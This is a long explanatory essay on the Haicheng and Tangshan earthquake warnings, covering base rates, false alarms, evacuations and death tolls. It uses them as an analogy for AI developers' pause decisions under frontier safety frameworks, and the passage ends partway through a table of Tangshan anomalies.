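# The Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes as a guide to pausing AI on warning signs

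## What is a precursor signal, and why compare earthquake warnings with AI pauses?

On the evening of 4 February 1975, an earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck near Haicheng, a city in Liaoning province in north-eastern China. Small shocks had shaken the district for days, local officials had issued warnings, and many people were outdoors when their houses fell. In a region of about a million people, 2,041 died, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates that an earthquake at that hour, in cold weather and a crowded district, might ordinarily have caused 100,000 casualties. At 3:42 am on 28 July 1976, an earthquake of magnitude 7.8 levelled Tangshan, about 450 kilometres from Haicheng. Most of the city's people were asleep, no official warning had reached them, and at least 242,000 died.

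The same national earthquake prediction programme covered both Haicheng and Tangshan. Popular accounts tend to treat Haicheng as the programme's triumph and Tangshan as its refutation. For anyone who has to act on an unclear sign, the more awkward questions are how strong the sign must be to justify evacuating a city, and how to count the times a similar sign appeared and no earthquake followed.

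Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models face a decision of this kind. Many have published frontier safety frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as policies on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI". A framework states which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a test result crosses a line. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve developers that had one. The line is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a pause. One example is the ability to give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. A pause is a decision by a developer or a government to stop or delay the training, release or use of a model. If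 a company stops training, the more capable model does not yet exist. If it only holds back the release, the model is on the company's own computers, where staff can keep working with it. Stopping use means withdrawing something customers already depend on.

An earthquake evacuation and an AI pause are similar enough to be worth comparing. In both cases, the possible harm is rare and very large, the warning sign usually has some innocent explanation, and the protective step is expensive whether or not the harm was coming. Seismologists can also check their signs against a long record of earthquakes, while AI developers have no comparable record. The comparison has limits. For example, an evacuation doesn't change the fault, while a pause gives engineers time to change the model that caused the worry.

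### The terms

A precursor signal is an observation, such as a smell of gas in the kitchen, that someone takes as evidence that a harmful event is more likely to happen soon. An observation can be a precursor signal even if no harmful event follows, as is the case with most smells of gas.

A foreshock is a smaller earthquake that comes before a larger one nearby, and nobody can recognise it as a foreshock until the larger one has happened. An anomaly is a reading or event that someone judges unusual, whether or not an earthquake follows, such as a change in the level of a well or in the electric current running through the ground. That judgement depends on knowing what is normal, which is hard to establish for the ground. Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes*, point out that the soil's resistance to electric current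 can vary with rain, temperature and frost, so an observer without several years of readings may mistake a seasonal change for a warning sign.

The probability of an event after a signal depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often the event happens in a given place and period, before considering any signal. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the signal appears before the event than at other times. Suppose a dog barks on 90% of nights with a burglar and 30% of nights without one. The likelihood ratio is three, so a bark triples the odds of a burglar. But if burglars come on one night in a thousand, the tripled odds are still only about three in a thousand, so nearly all barks are false alarms.

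What the householder should do depends on how burdensome each possible measure is. An action threshold is the probability of harm above which a protective measure is worth taking. A probability of three in a thousand may justify looking out of the window but surely does not justify calling the police. Someone who looks first, then switches on the lights, and calls the police only on hearing glass break is following a staged response, a series of increasingly burdensome measures, each with its own action threshold.

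Any rule for giving warnings, however crude, has four possible outcomes.

| | The event follows | The event does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: people are outside when the houses fall | False alarm: people sleep in the cold for nothing |
| **No warning** | Miss: people are inside when the houses fall | Correct silence: an ordinary night |

With a given set of signals, a more sensitive rule turns some misses into hits but also raises more false alarms. Chinese officials in the 1970s preferred this tradeoff, and had a maxim that a mistaken report was better than a missed one. For any rare event, the bottom right-hand cell contains by far the most cases. People record it least often, but it is needed to work out how often a signal appears when nothing is coming.

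### Prediction, probability and early warning

People use "earthquake warning" for three different things. In *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, USGS reserves "prediction" for a statement that gives the date and time, the place and the magnitude, all narrowly enough to be useful. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What’s the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example of announcing an earthquake for 7:45 tomorrow morning, which would almost certainly come true somewhere in the world but helps nobody.

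A statement of probability is a weaker claim than a prediction. The USGS puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within thirty years at 60 percent, a figure that can guide a building code but gives no reason to sleep outdoors tonight. Seismologists can also estimate chances over much shorter periods, mostly for aftershocks of a large earthquake, and the USGS calls these estimates forecasts. Governments sometimes act on them. In 1988, and again in August 1989, USGS scientists told California's emergency office that a larger shock could follow a recent one within five days, and the office issued public advisories. No larger shock came within five days either time, but the magnitude 6.9 Loma Prieta earthquake hit the San Francisco Bay region sixty-nine days after the second advisory. Both advisories were false alarms by their own terms, but anyone who had bolted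 a bookcase to the wall in August was still better off in October. Where a case falls in the table therefore depends partly on how long one waits for an earthquake before counting the warning as false.

Early warning is different again, because it begins after the earthquake has started. Instruments near the fault detect the first shaking and send an alert by cable and radio. The alert travels faster than the seismic waves, so more distant places get seconds or tens of seconds of notice. In the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Science Friday reports, the public broadcaster's alert gave about 90 seconds' notice; high-speed trains slowed automatically and pupils got under their desks. China had no such system in the 1970s.

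Some of the disagreement over Haicheng comes from different uses of the word "predict". The New Zealand seismologist Robin Adams, who visited the damaged area, called it the first major earthquake that anyone had predicted with enough certainty to warn the public. In *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975* (1976), he also wrote that there was no single prediction and that scientists had gradually narrowed down the time, place and size. The USGS now states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Both can be right if Adams meant a usable warning and the USGS means a complete, scientifically grounded statement.

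### The Chinese programme of 1966 to 1976

In March 1966 two earthquakes struck Xingtai, south of Beijing, and killed more than 8,000 people. *Earthquake Research in China* (1975), by Press, Bullock and colleagues, gives the magnitudes as 6.8 and 7.2. Premier Zhou Enlai visited the ruins and came back saying, "We must predict earthquakes." He told Li Siguang, the country's most senior geologist, to set up a monitoring programme, which Sornette and colleagues call the biggest ever conceived. Press, Bullock and colleagues toured nine Chinese cities with an American delegation in the autumn of 1974, a few months before the Haicheng earthquake. Their description is especially useful because the programme was not yet famous when they saw it.

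The delegation attributed China's investment in earthquake prediction to its housing, although most seismologists elsewhere thought stronger buildings were the safer investment. Chinese villagers commonly lived in mud or masonry houses with heavy tile or mud roofs, which collapse in strong shaking, and the country could not afford to rebuild them. An earthquake in 1556 had killed at least 820,000 people and another in 1920 had killed 180,000, and village houses were about as vulnerable in 1974 as they had been in the sixteenth century. Planners could not keep people off dangerous ground either, because farmers already worked virtually all the usable land. The remaining way to save people was to get them outside before an earthquake. In the United States, where light wooden houses withstand shaking well, the government was spending more than twice as much on earthquake engineering as on prediction.

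For five years each institute ran its own studies, without central coordination. The State Seismological Bureau, founded in 1971 within the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then took over the budget, distributed instruments and collected predictions from the provinces. It had only about 70 staff in 1974. Provincial seismological brigades, or smaller teams and groups in provinces without a brigade, did most of the work. They ran the regional seismographs, gathered the readings and issued the predictions. Nationally there were 17 standard seismograph stations, some 250 regional ones and about 10,000 paid workers, ten times the American number. The visitors doubted the figure of 10,000 until they had seen enough centres to find it believable.

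Amateurs formed the level below the brigades. Estimates of their number vary with what the writer was counting. Press and colleagues reported tens of thousands of people and more than 5,000 observation points in 1974, and a Canadian delegation heard a claim of 100,000 people a year later. Sornette and colleagues give a peak of 35,000 groups, in schools, factories and public buildings. Adams found that Liaoning alone had about 250 full-time workers, 10,000 part-time workers and about 700 simple meters for earth currents.

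Any school could set up such a meter. Pupils hammered two steel electrodes into the ground, joined them with a wire and measured the current with an ammeter. To measure resistivity, they needed four electrodes and had to pass their own current through the soil. Other observers buried a device that registered changes of stress in the earth, or drew well water and measured its radon, a radioactive gas, with a hand-held counter. Farmers noted the level of their wells and whether the water had turned muddy or begun to bubble, and telephoned the nearest authorities if their livestock behaved oddly. Professionals also surveyed tilting and sinking land, took magnetic readings and, most importantly, recorded small earthquakes. Adams knew of no technique that the Chinese were not trying. They mostly had no theory of why these methods should work, and planned to find out by seeing which signs came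 before earthquakes.

That plan is reasonable if someone carefully tracks the results, but the visitors doubted that this was happening. Press and colleagues saw no effort yet to design experiments or to test whether a signal stood out from the usual noise. They wrote that if a zoo keeper reported a sick tiger three days before an earthquake, the tiger might well be included in the data. In *Earthquake Prediction in China*, the Canadians Whitham, Berry and colleagues (1976) assessed each method separately. They found no systematic link between the amateurs' earth currents and nearby earthquakes. They thought better of the radon work, and at one station they saw a two-year record with no anomalies during a period with no local earthquakes, a rare documented case of a method correctly giving no warning. Some of the changes in tilt and in small earthquakes looked real to them, and foreshocks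 appeared to be the key indicator in many of the successful predictions. Both delegations relied on what their hosts chose to show them.

The politics of the time contributed greatly to this unevenness. The Cultural Revolution, the upheaval that Mao Zedong launched in 1966, halted much of Chinese science. Radicals accused scientists of living in an ivory tower, the Academy of Sciences lost most of its institutes, and the main geophysics journal published nothing from 1966 to 1973. Earthquake prediction survived and then grew. The Americans suspected that this was partly because it gave scientists a good answer to the radicals, since the work would plainly save lives and needed the help of the masses. The same politics made researchers reluctant to criticize one another's work, and the Bureau often accepted the brigades' claims without review. At their first briefing, the Americans heard that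 "some comrades" doubted that earthquakes could be predicted, and that these comrades were wrong because Chairman Mao had said it was possible.

The Chinese told the Americans of 11 successful predictions, and the Canadians of more than ten. A success meant an earthquake above magnitude 5 that struck within 50 kilometres of the predicted place, within two or three days of the predicted time and within one unit of the predicted magnitude, which is a fairly strict test. But when Whitham and colleagues asked how many false alarms and misses there had been, nobody could give them national figures for either, though these would now be the most useful records. From the incomplete list of successes, they inferred that several earthquakes of about magnitude 6 went unpredicted every year, many of them in Taiwan or in remote areas. Without fuller figures, the ten or eleven hits might reflect real skill,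 or so many warnings that some came true by chance.

The public seems to have tolerated false alarms more than the visitors expected. People may sometimes have camped in primitive conditions for as long as ten days. Adams wrote in 1976 that the Chinese blamed themselves for such failures because they had taken part in the observations, whereas westerners would have blamed the authorities. But Science Friday quotes him calling mass participation "an elaborate social bluff" that steered criticism away from the experts. On either account, participation made false alarms less politically damaging.

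A brigade or one of its local units could declare a danger, but the party authorities of the county, commune or city decided whether to evacuate. Whitham and colleagues noted that these authorities did not necessarily all decide the same way. Two neighbouring counties could receive the same reports and give their people different orders.

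## How did people near Haicheng come to be outdoors before the earthquake of February 1975?

On the evening of 4 February 1975, some people near Haicheng were outdoors because their county or commune had ordered them to leave their houses. Others were watching a film in the open air, and some had walked out on their own after a day of tremors. Officials had been forecasting an earthquake in the region for years, but until the last day their forecasts covered a wide area and a period of months, and the officials expected a much smaller shock.

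The story reached foreign readers in two versions. Liaoning officials who had taken part told the first to Adams, who visited in September 1975, and to Whitham and colleagues, who visited a few weeks later. Adams found the accounts remarkably consistent, but the head of the provincial seismological brigade accompanied him through the damaged area, so he was perhaps hearing one account several times. The second version is *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (2006), by Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada with Chen, Sun and Wang. They had gained access to formerly classified documents and to key people in the events, according to a magazine report quoted in *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006). Their version keeps the outline of the early chronology but differs on who made the decisions and how far the orders reached.

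### Forecasts for a whole region, 1970 to 1974

About 1970, China's national seismologists identified Liaoning as a province at higher risk than usual. Large earthquakes seemed to be moving towards it, from Xingtai in 1966 to the Tianjin area in 1967 and the Bohai Sea in July 1969. The seismologists also believed that the fault behind the 1969 earthquake extended into the province. After 1966, Liaoning had its first earthquakes above magnitude 4 since about 1940. Three large earthquakes were weak evidence of a pattern, but the province had a great deal of industry to protect, including one of China's largest steelworks at Anshan, and acting on the forecast was inexpensive and did not require anyone to leave home. The provincial brigade started work, and surveyors began to measure the slope of the ground.

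The next sign came from near Dalian, about 200 kilometres south of Haicheng, where surveyors repeatedly measured a short line across a fault to see whether one end was rising. Peng Funan, who then worked in the Dalian area's earthquake headquarters, writes in *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* that the line had shifted by 0.1 millimetres a year before 1973 and then by 2.5 millimetres from September 1973. The Canadian delegation heard that one year's tilting had equalled that of the previous twenty, but could not find out how anyone had estimated the earlier figure. At 0.1 millimetres a year, 2.5 millimetres is about twenty-five years' movement, so the twenty-year comparison was presumably extrapolated from a few years of readings.

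The State Seismological Bureau held a meeting on 7–9 June 1974 to weigh these signs. Most delegates expected an earthquake of magnitude 5 to 6 that year or the next, in a region that included Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea. They cited frequent small earthquakes between Beijing and Tianjin, the levelling results, a magnetic change at Dalian and a rise of more than 10 centimetres in sea level along the northern shore. According to the meeting's report, which Peng quotes, most seismologists expected a magnitude 7 earthquake in North China, partly because there had been a long dry spell, a hot winter and a cold spring in succession. On 29 June the State Council, China's cabinet, sent the report to seismological organisations around the country.

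Adams heard a narrower version, in which the June meeting had predicted an earthquake of about magnitude 6 in southern Liaoning. He also gathered that the meeting had named two other danger areas, but his hosts would not tell him which. The wording that Peng quotes covers the capital and several hundred kilometres of coast, and it came to be seen as a forecast of the Haicheng earthquake partly because an earthquake then happened there.

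Party leaders in Liaoning called a conference, ordered more amateur observation and began to teach the public about earthquakes. The brigade plotted each report of a change in a well, an odd electrical reading or a disturbed animal. The reports were scattered across the province, but the brigade interpreted them as falling along two lines that crossed near Yingkou, a coastal city south-west of Haicheng. It was not very sure of this, since its warnings up to January 1975 also covered Dandong, 170 kilometres to the east on the North Korean border.

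### A correct warning and a false alarm

By December 1974 reports of changes in wells had multiplied, and people were seeing snakes and rats come out of the ground. Science Friday reports that investigators later traced some of the anomalies to irrigation work, but officials did not know this at the time. On 20 December an emergency committee in the province concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 4 to 5 would occur within a few days, and local governments received the warning. Two days later a magnitude 4.8 shock struck near Liaoyang, on the edge of the area the committee had named. EARTH Magazine's *Earthquake prediction* places the shock 70 kilometres north of Haicheng.

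This was a fairly good hit, but the provincial seismologists then faced the hard question of whether the danger had passed. They decided that it had not, because the ground was still tilting and other anomalies were still increasing. They were right that a larger earthquake was coming, but the rising count of anomalies was poor evidence for it, since the province had spent six months recruiting people to look for them.

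The provincial earthquake office then predicted another shock of about magnitude 5 by 5 January, but it never came. Six hundred workers stayed away from work at an oilfield because of the warning. Adams heard separately that the authorities around Yingkou had moved people out of their houses for two days at about this time, a serious step in midwinter. The two reports may describe one alarm or two. Either way, the officials had caused disruption with a false alarm, and the prediction had expired thirty days before the great earthquake.

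The false alarms may also have led to some deaths in February. According to *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (*Nautilus*, 2016), some residents refused to leave their homes then because they thought the warning was another false alarm. People in many places told Adams a story that gave a different reason, which he called a fable. In it, a few stubborn old men stayed inside and died because they did not believe that the party could predict earthquakes.

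### The meetings of January 1975

On 3 January, while the alarm was still in force, provincial leaders met officials from the southern districts, identified an area about 50 kilometres in radius around Yingkou and Haicheng as the most likely location, and ordered emergency exercises. Yingkou city practised measures for its hospitals, shops and transport, and planners at Anshan worked out how to evacuate the mines. A week later the provincial seismologists forecast a magnitude 6 earthquake within one or two months, either around Yingkou and Haicheng or at the eastern end of the peninsula. The national bureau met on 13 January and broadly agreed, though it expected magnitude 5.5 to 6 in one of those two areas during the first half of the year. On 28 January the provincial seismologists passed this on to officials from every district in the peninsula and asked them to take precautions.

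In Adams's account, local authorities were told on 28 January that a large earthquake was imminent. The wording may have become more urgent as it passed down from the bureau, or people may have remembered it that way afterwards. A forecast for the next five months would give a commune reason to store tents, but little reason to start sleeping in them.

The forecast magnitude was also much too low. An earthquake of magnitude 7.3 releases roughly ninety times the energy of one of magnitude 6. The programme's test for a successful prediction allowed an error of one unit of magnitude, so the January forecasts would have failed it. Officials at the national bureau told the Canadians that the prediction had been right in place and time but wrong in magnitude.

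In the last week of January, communes got tents ready and formed small groups to plan how to help the old, the young and the disabled. These measures required few resources and would still be useful if the earthquake did not come until May.

Cao Xianqing went much further. He was a former army officer who ran the earthquake office in Yingkou County, next to Haicheng County. He supervised a network of amateur observatories and made sure that every commune in the county had its own earthquake office. In late January he became convinced that a large earthquake was close. He organised a communications group, a rescue team and a transport team, collected thousands of items of winter clothing and had about 25 tonnes of food baked.

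Few officials in the story did more to prepare than Cao, but his main reason for expecting an earthquake was a superstition. *Nautilus* reports that he later admitted relying partly on the small earthquakes and mostly on a book called *Serendipitous Historical Records of Yingchuan*. According to the book, heavy autumn rains would "surely be followed" by a winter earthquake, and the autumn of 1974 had been wet. If the earthquake had not come until summer, he would probably have been remembered as a crank who wasted the county's food.

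### From the first small shock to the earthquake

The sign that finally led people to act came from a single seismograph station at Shipengyu, in the foothills east of Yingkou city, some 20 kilometres from where the earthquake would start. Whitham and colleagues called its position fortuitous. On 1 February the station recorded a shock of magnitude 0.4, too weak for anyone to feel. An earthquake sends out two kinds of wave that travel at different speeds, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Here the gap was 2.5 seconds, which put the source about 20 kilometres away. The staff had apparently never recorded so close a shock before. Seven more followed on 2 February with almost the same gap, which suggested that they all came from one small patch of rock.

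On 3 February people felt a shock of magnitude 2.4, and from about six in the evening the shocks became much larger and more frequent. The station staff told the provincial seismologists, and the revolutionary committee that governed the province, that a large earthquake might come within one or two days. By then they had probably recorded about fifty shocks, none above magnitude 3. At 12.35 am on 4 February, about six hours after the shocks intensified, the provincial seismologists told the provincial party committee, which could order an evacuation, to expect a major earthquake soon in the Haicheng–Yingkou area.

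Provincial officials did not order an evacuation overnight. People became more willing to leave their houses after the largest foreshock, of magnitude 4.7, struck at 7.51 am. Some local officials told residents to go outside, and in other places residents went out without any order. The provincial party committee telephoned instructions more than nine hours after the night report, to Haicheng and Yingkou at 10 am according to the Canadian account, or to the whole province at 10.30 am according to Peng's.

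Adams, Whitham and colleagues, and Peng all put the main evacuation orders on 4 February, the day of the earthquake. *Nautilus* puts them on the morning of 3 February, and the USGS page *Historic Earthquakes* also has officials evacuating Haicheng the day before the earthquake. The earlier date is hard to believe, because the station had recorded just eight close shocks by the end of 2 February and the sharp increase began only on the evening of 3 February.

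The shocks were most frequent in the morning, and 388 of the 527 foreshocks the station recorded came between midnight and noon. After that they became less and less frequent until the main earthquake. A harmless swarm of small shocks would look much the same as it ended. Officials relying only on the tremors could reasonably have decided that afternoon that the worst was over and sent people home to get warm.

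At 2 pm, the provincial seismologists met in Haicheng with twelve army commanders and party leaders from Haicheng and Yingkou counties. Adams says the meeting produced a general warning to both counties to expect an earthquake within two days. Shops closed, and staff moved hospital patients into temporary shelters. The Canadians heard that communes were ordered by broadcast to build simple shelters and leave their houses, and that militiamen patrolled in the cold and forced out most of those who had gone back indoors. Peng's list of measures sounds more modest, and includes stopping work at hazardous chemical factories, watching the reservoirs, packing away precision instruments and removing people from dangerous buildings.

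The warning did not cover everybody. Adams was unsure whether it had reached the outlying villages, and he learned that the area under immediate evacuation stopped just south of Anshan, a city of about a million people. Anshan is some 50 kilometres north of the epicentre, the point on the surface above where an earthquake begins. Evacuating the city would have meant shutting the steelworks because of a few hundred small tremors. The earthquake destroyed some old chimneys there, but the steelworks kept running.

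In Shipengyu, the village where the seismograph station was, a film projectionist who was worried about further shocks showed films outdoors to draw people from their homes. The earthquake struck at 7.36 pm, five and a half hours after the meeting in Haicheng.

The sources give different sizes for the shocks in this sequence.

| Shock | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1974 | 4.8 (Adams; Whitham and colleagues) | 5.2 (Science Friday) |
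| Largest foreshock, 4 February | 4.7 (Adams; Whitham and colleagues) | 5.1 (Science Friday) |
| Main earthquake, 4 February | 7.0 (*Historic Earthquakes*) | 7.5 (Sornette and colleagues) |

Most accounts give the main earthquake a magnitude of 7.3. The figures probably differ mostly because seismologists use several magnitude scales, which measure different parts of the shaking. For each of the two smaller shocks, the figures differ by exactly 0.4, which looks more like a change of scale than a mistake. The choice of figure affects whether the warning of 20 December got the magnitude right, since 4.8 falls inside the predicted range of 4 to 5 and 5.2 falls just outside it.

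### One official prediction or many local decisions

According to Adams, scientists narrowed the prediction using first the pattern of past earthquakes, then the tilting of the ground and finally the foreshocks. An American delegation visited China in 1976, and its report, *Prediction of the Haicheng Earthquake* (Raleigh and colleagues, 1977), found that the prediction rested mainly on the foreshocks. The version that spread abroad merged these steps into one decisive act. *Earthquake Prediction*, from the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute, said that the government had evacuated nearly a million people and that no one had died.

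Wang and his co-authors rejected this version. Kelly (2023), in *This Day in History*, reports their findings that the authorities had made no official short-term prediction and that the foreshocks alone had triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate. Evacuation was uncoordinated and varied from place to place. They called the prediction "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement, and good luck", but they did not call it a fraud, and Kelin Wang has described it as legitimate.

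Peng defends the official claim. The geologist Kenneth Hsu, a former fellow student, had written to him that the Haicheng success was a story of "self-praise" by the Party. Peng replied with his chronology and argued that the telephoned instructions and the 2 pm meeting together amounted to a formal declaration of an imminent earthquake.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as official. All sides accept that provincial seismologists thought a large earthquake was near, that they told the party so during the night, and that the province sent out instructions in the morning. These told officials to take precautions in a named area and so served as a usable warning, which supports Peng. But they were not a prediction in the strict sense, and the last magnitude anyone had suggested was about 6, so Wang and his co-authors are right about the science. China's Institute of Earthquake Forecasting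 now considers the prediction imperfect but useful.

More importantly, the reconstruction found that much depended on whether a county had someone like Cao, whether a commune heard about the meeting in time, and whether a family was frightened enough by the morning's shock to go out without being told. The early accounts instead describe a chain of command in which seismologists advised, the party ordered and the masses obeyed.

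The significance of the other anomalies is less clear. Sornette and colleagues counted reports of unusual wells, radon, earth currents, ground movement and so on, leaving out the small earthquakes, and found that the number of reports accelerated before the Haicheng earthquake. But the amount of watching also rose steeply after June 1974, so the acceleration may not reflect a real signal. The Canadians wondered whether peasants who expected an earthquake were noticing more odd animal behaviour. The anomalies still kept officials worried through January, so tents, food and plans were ready when the foreshocks began.

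Even the foreshocks were a sign that nobody could explain. Jones, Wang and colleagues (1983), in *The Foreshock Sequence of the February 4, 1975, Haicheng Earthquake (M=7.3)*, used arrival times at six local stations to locate each shock. The early ones all came from a patch of rock about 2 kilometres across, and after the largest foreshock the activity spread along a zone 6 kilometres long. The main earthquake then began 6 kilometres to the south, at a shallower depth and on a different fault. Jones and colleagues calculated that the foreshocks had added very little stress to that fault and probably did not trigger the earthquake directly. So the officials of 4 February had no theory from which to predict that a swarm in one place would end in a magnitude 7.3 earthquake close by. They knew from past experience that small shocks sometimes come before large ones.

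### How many people died

The Chinese government did not release casualty figures at the time, and the first ones to reach foreigners were far too low. Officials told the Canadians that 250 to 300 people had died in two counties with a population of 1.6 million. Whitham and colleagues thought this reasonable given what they had learned in the villages. In one badly damaged commune of 35,000 people, 20 had died, and in a village of 2,500, three had died. If those two rates had held across 1.6 million people, the toll would have been between 900 and 1,900. The places on the tour were probably worse hit than average, which would lower the estimate, but the village figures still fit the later toll better than the official figure does.

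That later toll is 2,041. IKCEST's *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018), from an engineering knowledge centre under UNESCO, breaks the deaths down by cause. Some sources give only the first row of its figures, 1,328, as the death toll, which is why both totals are in circulation.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The earthquake directly | 1,328 | 4,292 |
| Cold | 372 | 6,578 |
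| Fire | 341 | 980 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,850 |

IKCEST attributes the fires to the earthquake, so the 341 people who burned to death died after it. Those who froze to death most likely also died in the days that followed. The afternoon evacuation had lasted only five and a half hours when the earthquake struck, which is too short to account for most of the 6,578 cold injuries. Survivors spent the rest of the winter in shelters made from branches, bedsheets, tarpaulin and straw. They cooked in and around these shelters and used fire for heat and light, which started many of the fires. The totals do not rule out that a few people froze to death while waiting outdoors before the earthquake, and any such deaths would have resulted from the warning.

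Cold and fire killed 713 people, more than a third of all who died. Most of them had survived the collapse of the buildings, whether because of the warning or by luck, and then died because they had no warm and safe place to stay. Cao had stocked winter clothing because of this danger.

### How many lives the warnings saved

The highest estimates of lives saved come from mistaking casualties for deaths. The figure of 150,000, often given as the number of lives saved, is an estimate of casualties, dead and injured together, for a comparable earthquake without a warning. The USGS figure of 100,000 is also for casualties. *Nautilus* compares the 150,000 with an actual count of about 25,000 casualties, including just over 2,000 deaths. That casualty count is roughly twice IKCEST's total, probably because IKCEST leaves out lighter injuries.

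Without a warning, the estimated 100,000 to 150,000 casualties would have included roughly 8,000 to 35,000 deaths, if the same proportion had died as in the actual earthquake. That proportion was about one in twelve in the *Nautilus* figures and nearly one in four in IKCEST's stricter count, which covers only people the earthquake harmed directly. The Canadians wrote that the warning had undoubtedly saved tens of thousands of lives, which is possible at the upper end of this range but too high at the lower end. The range depends on casualty estimates that may not have allowed for the local houses.

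Many homes in the region had wooden frames, which Wang and his co-authors found withstood the shaking reasonably well. This is compatible with the reports of heavy damage, because a house can lose its walls and count as destroyed while its frame still holds up the roof. Adams wrote that virtually all houses in the central zone were destroyed, and the Canadians heard that half the houses in the wider area were destroyed or badly damaged. Falling roofs cause most earthquake deaths in village houses. In one brigade the Canadians heard about, 80 percent of the houses were destroyed and nobody died. Evacuation, the timber frames, or both may explain why everyone survived.

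The earthquake struck at 7.36 pm, when the most dangerous buildings were mostly empty. These were the newer ones of unreinforced brick and concrete, which served as schools, offices and department stores. At eleven in the morning they would have been full, unless officials had already closed them. But on a winter evening nearly everyone would normally have been indoors at home. The Canadians believed that many people in the communes would already have been in bed, and heard that the shaking was so strong that nobody inside could have walked out.

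Some people left their homes unprompted because of the foreshocks, and they would have been safer even if the province had employed no seismologists. The official warning made a difference only for those who would otherwise have stayed inside or gone back in, and nobody counted them. Comparing neighbouring communes with similar houses and shaking, one with an evacuation order and one without, would give a better estimate than any regional total. The Canadians recorded deaths in three places but not how many people in each had been outside.

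It seems safe to conclude that the warnings saved thousands of lives, but tens of thousands is a guess. Even saving thousands depended on the timing. The warning was for the next two days, and the earthquake came on the first evening, before people had to decide whether to sleep in straw shelters or at home. Adams's hosts agreed with him that if it had come in the early morning instead, many people would probably have gone home by then.

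## Were there warnings before the Tangshan earthquake of July 1976?

The Tangshan earthquake struck in the early hours of 28 July 1976, nearly eighteen months after the one at Haicheng. It began about 11 kilometres beneath the city. Shaking in the city reached degree XI, which *Tangshan earthquake, 1976* describes as the second strongest on the Chinese scale, and nearly every building at least partly collapsed. The Taipei Times reported in 2006 that a magnitude 7.1 shock about fifteen hours later killed survivors still trapped in the rubble.

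Some forecasters had expected an earthquake in the region that summer, and one county had moved most of its people outdoors two days before the Tangshan earthquake. Whether officials ignored a usable warning depends on exactly what the forecasters said and how often similar readings had been false alarms.

### The death toll and why it was so high

The official death toll is 242,469. In Tangshan city, 148,022 people died, about one in eight residents. Another 69,210 died in the surrounding prefecture, 24,398 in Tianjin and 839 elsewhere in Hebei province.

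The government first published a death toll in November 1979, and much higher figures circulated before then. Within days of the earthquake, an oceanographer who ran an international tsunami centre estimated 700,000 to 750,000 deaths by analogy with the earthquake of 1556. Many of the victims in 1556 had lived in caves dug into hillsides, and Tangshan had no such dwellings. The figure of about 655,000, which *Earthquake forecasting and its verification* still gives as an unofficial estimate, comes from a document that Taiwan's intelligence service said it had obtained. The document gave a toll of 655,237 and was dated nine days after the earthquake, when nobody could have counted the deaths so precisely.

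Historians who compared government files reached a more credible figure of at least 300,000. They started with the 263,299 deaths counted in an internal Tangshan report of September 1976, then added 17,599 missing people, 12,000 badly injured patients who had left for hospitals elsewhere and never returned, and 680 deaths at military sites. The total is about 293,600, even assuming that every missing person and absent patient died. The other deaths needed to reach 300,000 must be those of injured people who died later and went unrecorded. The true toll was probably somewhat above the official one, but 300,000 looks more like an upper estimate than a minimum.

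Tangshan was mainly a city of unreinforced brick, and its engineers had designed almost nothing to withstand an earthquake. The historical record had given them little reason to. Li and Sornette (2025) mapped the cluster of earthquakes around the city in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings* and found only four from before 1970, the largest a magnitude 5.5 in 1795. The disaster was worse because nearly everyone was asleep indoors. About 10,000 miners were underground, where they were probably safer than their families in the brick houses above, and most reportedly got out within hours.

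Confidence in prediction may also have discouraged rebuilding. Chen Qifu and Kelin Wang, writing about the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, argued that promoting successful predictions "led to a false sense of security", the Los Angeles Times reported. It is hard to say how far this applied to Tangshan in 1976. Engineers did strengthen some bridges in the region after the Haicheng earthquake, and those bridges survived with slight damage.

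### Many anomalies but no foreshocks

People who say Tangshan had no warning often mean that it had no foreshocks, and this seems to be correct. Nobody felt small shocks beforehand, and Carmichael (2022) also notes their absence. Families in Tangshan therefore didn't have the reason to sleep outside that foreshocks had given families in Haicheng.

Li and Sornette looked for a subtler sign in the earlier earthquakes. Earthquakes normally become about ten times as common with each step down in magnitude. They fitted this rule to the earthquakes recorded near each city before its disaster, then simulated 10,000 catalogues to test whether chance alone could produce a main shock that stood out so far from the rest. It would do so 0.3 to 1 percent of the time for Haicheng and 2 to 5 percent for Tangshan. They concluded that any signal before Tangshan was weaker and more diffuse than the one before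 Haicheng, and cautioned that they had few earlier events to test. The test also requires the size of the main shock, so nobody could have used it before the earthquake.

There were many anomalies of other kinds. In 1981 the Chinese scientist Jian-zhong Zheng published a list of those recorded before both earthquakes, and Sornette and colleagues based their analysis on it. The list for Tangshan has 159 entries, of which 15 fall in the third year before the earthquake, 25 in the second and 102 in the last. Nearly all the entries come from eight kinds of measurement.

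| Kind of anomaly | Number listed | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Stress in the ground | 31 | Some at Tangshan, but more around Beijing |
| Radon in well water | 29 | Across the Beijing–Tianjin–Tangshan area, with some late ones over 400 km from the epicentre |
| Well level | 21 | Across the same area, with no focus on Tangshan |
| Resistivity of the soil | 20 | Across the same area, with no focus on Tangshan |
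| Earth currents | 15 | Far away at first, then closer to Tangshan, all in the last 100 days |
| Gravity | 14 | Scattered, and tending to be farther away as the earthquake approached |
| Levelling of the ground | 11 | Mostly along the edge of the plain |
| Magnetism | 11 | Mostly in the east, and tending to be farther away as the earthquake approached |

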